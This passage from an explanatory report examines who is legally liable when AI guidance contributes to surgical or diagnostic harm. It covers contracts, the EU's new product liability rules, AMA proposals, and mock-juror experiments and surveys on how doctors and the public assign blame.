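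Whether a surgeon can defend overriding a warning depends partly on how often such warnings are right. On the SAGES test videos, Xiang and colleagues' model rejected 246 views as inadequate, 213 of them (87%) correctly. If a surgeon achieved an adequate view in 90% of operations, only about 16% of the model's rejections would be correct, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. Overriding one would then be much easier to defend, provided the surgeon had looked again first. The log would contain the ignored warning, but the surgeon's lawyers would have to obtain earlier records to show that many previous warnings were false.

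If the hospital had required surgeons to use the assistant, and the assistant wrongly approved the view, the hospital would be more exposed to liability because it chose the tool and did not let surgeons work without it. The surgeon would still be exposed if the mistake was visible on the screen, since the hospital required surgeons to consult the assistant, not to obey it. Even an instruction to obey would probably not excuse an obviously dangerous cut. Courts have well-established rules on unsafe equipment and employers' responsibilities, but little experience applying them to required AI advice.

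In the third version, a colleague photographs the screen with a phone and gets a reply from a consumer chatbot that the view looks adequate. The surgeon's position is weakest in this version because the surgeon relied on a tool that the hospital had not tested or approved. A hospital that employs the surgeon would still usually be liable for the surgeon's negligence, and might also be at fault itself if it knew about the practice and did nothing. The chatbot company would argue that it never intended this use, and the patient could reply that the use was foreseeable and the company had not prevented it. The law on this is unsettled, and the patient may never learn that anyone used a chatbot.

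Finally, suppose an artery tears, blood fills the camera view and the surgeon thinks there are 20 seconds to stop the bleeding. The assistant marks the bile duct as the artery, and the surgeon clips it. Courts judge a clinician by the circumstances, including a real emergency, so the surgeon has a better defence than in the original case. But surgeons can often gain time by pressing on the bleeding point, so an expert would ask whether the surgeon really had only 20 seconds.

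The developer's liability depends on how it advertised the assistant and what uses its instructions prohibited. If it advertised the assistant for sudden bleeding, it can't easily argue that the surgeon should have paused to check the answer. The FDA already presumes that clinicians have no time for such checks in an emergency. If the instructions prohibited use when blood obscured the view, responsibility would shift towards the surgeon, and towards the hospital if it had not passed on the restriction. Although the rule about emergencies is well settled, it is unclear how it affects a developer's defences.

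### Contracts that move the cost

The party that a court holds liable may not be the one that finally pays, because a contract can include an indemnification clause, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer against claims from clinical use, and the patient wins $2 million from the developer, the hospital may have to pay it. A clause can also require the developer to cover the hospital's losses.

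Contracts can also cap the developer's liability. If the cap is one year's fees of $100,000, a hospital that paid a patient $2 million might recover only a twentieth of that from the developer, even if the assistant's advice was the main cause of the harm. Other clauses state that the software only provides information, or that the clinician makes every decision and must verify every output.

The contract normally can't remove the patient's right to sue, because the patient did not sign it. It can still affect the claim. The court used the HeartWise licence, for example, to decide what the developer was responsible for. An independent surgeon who accepts such terms may also be uninsured for the resulting liability, because malpractice insurance often excludes liability that a doctor has taken on by contract.

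NSO advises buyers to use their bargaining power while vendors are competing for customers. It recommends asking for indemnification, adequate insurance held by the developer, information to help with monitoring, and an agreement that disclaimers in the terms of use don't apply. A large hospital group may get these terms, but a surgeon who clicks "accept" on a phone cannot negotiate them.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

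The EU's new Product Liability Directive solves several problems that patients face in claims against developers. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, so for some years the outcome of a case could depend on the date of the software. Each member state has to put the directive into its own law.

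The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital computer or in the cloud. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, a court must consider any failure to do so. A company that sold the assistant as a safeguard against bile duct injury would therefore be more exposed to liability than one that sold it as a teaching aid.

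The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. In the bile-duct case, this might include test results, the version history and records of similar errors. The court can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, but must protect trade secrets.

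If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If an assistant kept approving a frozen picture, that would probably count as an obvious malfunction, but misreading unclear anatomy might not.

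The court also presumes that a defect caused the injury if the patient has established the defect and the injury is typical of it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely for the court to presume them. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that the surgeon had decided to clip before the assistant responded.

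A surgeon's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may be able to recover part of that from the surgeon or hospital. Contracts can't limit the patient's rights under the directive. If the assistant relies on a defective general model from another company, that company can be liable as the maker of a component. For products from outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer. These rules make it more likely that at least one defendant can pay.

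A hospital can count as a manufacturer if it builds an assistant for its own use or substantially modifies a product. Fine-tuning a model on local videos might therefore expose the hospital to product liability as well as negligence claims.

Courts have yet to decide whether an assistant's answer counts as part of a product or only as information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer might argue that the same applies to an assistant's answer, but that argument seems weak because the directive covers AI systems and producing answers is what the software does.

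The EU's new product liability directive doesn't make it easier to prove that a surgeon or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but abandoned it in 2025. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs product liability. It is based on the EU's old rules and does not clearly cover standalone software.

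### The American Medical Association's proposals

In the United States, doctors are pressing hardest for change. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that, in the framework, the AMA argues physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI tools when they do not control how the tools are developed and deployed. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses in the framework.

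Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended. The AMA also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Organisations that require a particular product to be used would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

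Nashville Medical News describes an earlier AMA policy under which anyone who requires doctors to use AI would take on all the applicable liability. The policy also placed responsibility on whoever is best able to know about a risk and prevent it.

This principle is the best argument for the proposals. A surgeon can't retrain the assistant or stop the developer from changing it overnight. In an example from the AMA, the system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to check which results it received. Making the surgeon pay for such an error would do little to prevent another, but the developer would have a reason to improve the product if it had to pay. Fear of lawsuits could also discourage surgeons from using a system that prevents injuries.

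But in the original bile-duct case, the surgeon is the last person who can prevent the injury, and protection from liability could weaken the surgeon's incentive to look again. The proposal may limit that danger because it protects only physicians who use a product as intended. If the instructions require the surgeon to confirm the anatomy, a surgeon who did not would lose the protection. But if every product came with such an instruction, the protection would rarely apply. A law would have to state how much checking is required, and whether that changes when the surgeon has only 20 seconds.

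Other bodies put more responsibility on doctors. An AMA representative complained to Law360 that physicians would be solely liable for harm from these tools under principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors. The AMA favoured "shared liability" at the time, but its November proposal could leave a physician with no liability in some cases.

The strongest objection to a law protecting surgeons from liability is that the patient could lose the defendant who is easiest to sue and most likely to be insured. Suppose an injury costs $2 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the blame to the developer and 30% to the surgeon. The developer is a failing start-up that can pay only $500,000. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient gets $500,000 from the developer and $600,000 from the surgeon's insurer, or $1.1 million. If the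 law protects the surgeon, the patient gets only the developer's $500,000.

If the developer had $2 million of the insurance that the AMA proposes, and the law made it responsible for the surgeon's share too, the patient could recover everything. A legislature that adopted the AMA's plan should therefore require the insurance before it protects the physicians. It would also need to make claims against developers easier to prove, perhaps with disclosure rules and presumptions like the EU's. Otherwise the patient might still lose the case because they couldn't prove causation.

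A no-fault scheme would avoid much of this argument. New Zealand compensates patients for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of negligence. Under such a scheme, the patient with the injured bile duct would not need to prove why the surgeon clipped the duct or whether the assistant was defective. The scheme would need another way to make developers and hospitals prevent injuries, such as charging more to those whose products or operations cause the most harm.

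## How doctors, the public and mock jurors assign blame

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor's mistake was reasonable. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the two sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Few cases involving medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers give people invented cases and ask them to judge. The mock-juror experiments below all involve specialised tools that recommend a dose or read a scan, not language models.

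### Following or rejecting a recommended dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran the earliest of these experiments in March 2020 and reported it in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with the help of an approved AI tool that the hospital used routinely. The tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

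In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less blame.

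| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Larger dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

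(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. Participants therefore gave more weight to the AI's advice than to standard practice, although malpractice law has traditionally taken what other doctors do as its starting point.

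Every patient came to harm after the doctor either followed bad advice from the AI or rejected good advice. People judged the doctors who rejected good advice more harshly.

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that Americans showed the same pattern in 2023, but the benefit of following the AI was only 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the slightly different wording of the question may have affected the answers. Either way, the later result suggests a much weaker legal reason to follow the AI.

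The German physicians were the most lenient group overall, and they rated following the AI's advice equally highly for both doses. They worked at four university hospitals and may have had less courtroom experience than the experts a German court would choose.

### Missing what the AI found

The chemotherapy experiments had no version without AI, so they can't show whether having the tool made doctors better or worse off. A 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI* included one. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged two lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant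 to one of five versions of the facts about AI.

In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it but the radiologist disagreed. Bernstein calls the extra blame in the last case an "AI penalty".

Some extra blame may be justified, because a warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But the participants also knew that the warning was correct, which the radiologist could not have known. The legal test excludes that hindsight, but ordinary people may find it hard to ignore.

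Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame on the radiologist. Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, this information lowered the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as infallible and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

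That explanation fits a radiologist who overrode the AI better than one who agreed with it. When the radiologist agreed, a low error rate for the AI's all-clear results may instead have persuaded people that the bleeding was hard to see, or that agreeing was reasonable. A high error rate might have made the radiologist look worse for agreeing.

The effect of error rates on jurors gives surgeons another reason to log every warning. A jury that knew how often a system's warnings were false might view an ignored warning differently from a jury that heard only that the AI had been right.

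### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow made a difference. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about the same brain case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it.

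Participants decided that the radiologist had not met the duty of care in 74.7% of the single-read cases (106 of 142) and 52.9% of the double-read cases (74 of 140). The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the difference in blame came from how the radiologist had worked.

The experiment can't show whether reading the scan twice helped or whether forming an opinion before seeing the AI's was enough. It still suggests that surgeons who state their own judgement before turning on an overlay might face less blame if they then overrule it and are wrong.

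### Whom the public holds responsible

Mock jurors decide whether a doctor was at fault, while survey respondents are more often asked who should be responsible, and most name the doctor. The review *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey by Khullar and colleagues in which both the American public (66.0%) and physicians (57.3%) most often held the physician responsible for an error in care involving AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to name the company that sold the AI (43.8% compared with 32.9%). The physicians' percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents could evidently blame more than one party.

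Each group was thus somewhat more willing than the other to blame someone else. But the groups differed by only about nine percentage points on whether physicians should be responsible, and most physicians accepted that they should be.

Whom people hold responsible also depends on what they are asked. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, a survey of 500 American adults, more than 80% said the mental health professional would be responsible for a medical error made with the help of AI. The answer option described the professional as the one "who made the decision", which may have encouraged people to choose it. When asked who had to ensure that the program was safe, only 27% chose the professional and 45.8% chose the company. The law divides responsibility in a similar way, between negligence and product liability.

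The largest survey about surgery, *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022), gave a very different result. It collected answers from 2,191 people in 78 countries during 2020. Hani Marcus, the surgeon in the London pituitary operation, was one of the researchers. Participants read five stories about robots and chose the party most responsible for the harm.

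In the story closest to AI guidance, a surgeon uses a robotic telescope to locate an important blood vessel. The telescope malfunctions and gives inaccurate information, and the surgeon cuts the vessel. Although the surgeon had made every decision, 69.6% blamed the manufacturer.

The wording probably explains much of this result, because the story states that the robot malfunctioned. In a real lawsuit, such as those over TruDi, the two sides may spend years arguing over whether the device malfunctioned. A model that misreads unclear anatomy may also seem less clearly broken than a faulty telescope.

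In the last story, a robot develops a new technique for pancreatic cancer and performs the operation, while the surgeon only refers the patient. A third of participants still considered the surgeon most responsible, while 36.7% chose the manufacturer and 23.3% the hospital. Jamjoom and colleagues warn that surgeons could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they did not control. However, the researchers recruited participants through social media and a paid online platform, so the percentages don't represent any country's population.

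### What surgeons and other doctors think

Surgeons seem to prefer shared responsibility. Braunstein, Farooq and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, surveyed 94 people in Ireland and asked who should be primarily responsible if AI led to complications. Most consultants, trainees and students wanted several parties to share responsibility. The survey included only 14 consultants and 17 trainees. Twelve of the trainees (about 71%) had moderate to extreme concern about liability, while nine of the consultants (64%) had little or none.

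The cardiothoracic review also describes six focus groups with 18 surgeons from the EU and the United States. The surgeons accepted that they remained responsible when they used AI, but were less certain about the manufacturer's liability. They thought it important to inform patients and obtain their consent.

In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) say surgeons should disclose the AI's role, the safeguards and their own experience with the system. This is feasible for a planned overlay, but much harder when an anaesthetist turns to a chatbot in an emergency, because the patient is already unconscious. None of these surveys asked anaesthetists or emergency doctors about such a case.

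Physicians elsewhere object to being held responsible for systems they can't control. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted an identifiable doctor behind every decision. The physicians agreed, but pointed out that they had no say in how the systems worked. The American Medical Association makes the same argument in its proposals on liability.

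### Responsible but relieved

Interviews can show how doctors who already use language models feel about responsibility. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, most often to get ideas about a diagnosis.

Eleven trainees said that responsibility stays with the doctor. The trainees did not think "The LLM said so" justified a decision, but they also described relief, because an outside perspective made decisions feel easier. Seven worried that doctors with AI support might feel less responsible or leave decisions to the model. One said that responsibility could be truly shared only if the manufacturer accepted legal liability.

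A chatbot may be as reassuring as the senior colleague in the English catheter case, but it can't share the duty of care, so the doctor remains just as liable. If the doctor then checks less carefully because of that reassurance, both the patient's risk and the doctor's legal risk increase.

The trainees were most tempted to rely on a model when no colleague was available. One said that in hospital you just call the senior physician, but in general practice you are on your own and more inclined to ask AI. An anaesthetist working alone at night may be in a similar position.

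The interviews can't show whether the trainees actually checked less. The trainees had volunteered, and some may have given the answers they thought a responsible doctor should give. But three admitted that a model's answer had at some point come close to strongly influencing them.

### Will doctors defer, or ignore warnings?

If juries punish doctors more for rejecting correct advice than for following wrong advice, a doctor who is unsure has a reason to defer. The American experiments support the claim about juries. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, told Penn State Health News in *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe for radiologists. This caution causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests.

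Some physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study about psychiatry, feared legal trouble if their own assessment differed from the AI's. But none of this research measured whether fear of a lawsuit changed a treatment decision.

Doctors who use AI every day don't necessarily trust it over their own judgment. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who worked with a tool for finding brain bleeds. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The survey can't rule out that radiologists might still order another scan after a warning they don't believe, to protect themselves if they are sued.

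The experiments give little support for the fear that doctors will ignore useful warnings because juries punish any reliance on AI. People were no harsher on a radiologist who had agreed with a mistaken AI than on one who had worked without AI, and German physicians did not penalise a colleague for following AI advice to give five times the usual dose. Surveys in which the public holds doctors responsible don't show that people consider using AI careless.

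False alarms are a more likely reason for doctors to ignore warnings. Only 18.5% of the 65 radiologists thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Alarm fatigue may also lead surgeons to dismiss a correct warning, and a jury may then blame them for it.

The radiology experiments also left out cases in which a false alarm harms the patient. For example, a surgeon might abandon keyhole surgery because of a mistaken warning and make a large incision that becomes infected. If juries readily excused that decision, obeying every warning would be safest for the surgeon but not for the patient.

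### From individual opinions to a verdict

Participants in these experiments read a short case and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and then deliberate, which could reduce or increase the effect of AI. In the experiment on reading scans, 74.7% of individuals sided with the patient after a single read and 52.9% after a double read. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from such people, a majority would initially favour the patient in about 94% of juries after a single read and 47% after a double read. If the initial majority usually won, the choice between a single and a double read would affect verdicts much more than it affected individual opinions, but a persuasive expert could just as easily remove the difference.

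Participants in the experiments also judged only the doctor. A jury in the bile-duct case might have to divide the blame among the surgeon, the hospital and the developer, and people who can blame a company may be more lenient towards the surgeon.

There is still little evidence on surgery. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 protocol, describes a planned experiment on how Romanian adults view increasing AI involvement in facial surgery, but there are no results yet. Jurors might be less forgiving of a surgeon who consulted an unapproved chatbot than of a doctor who used the hospital's own tool. They might be more forgiving of a surgeon who had 20 seconds to decide than of a radiologist who could have looked at the scan again. None of the mock-juror experiments has tested either possibility.
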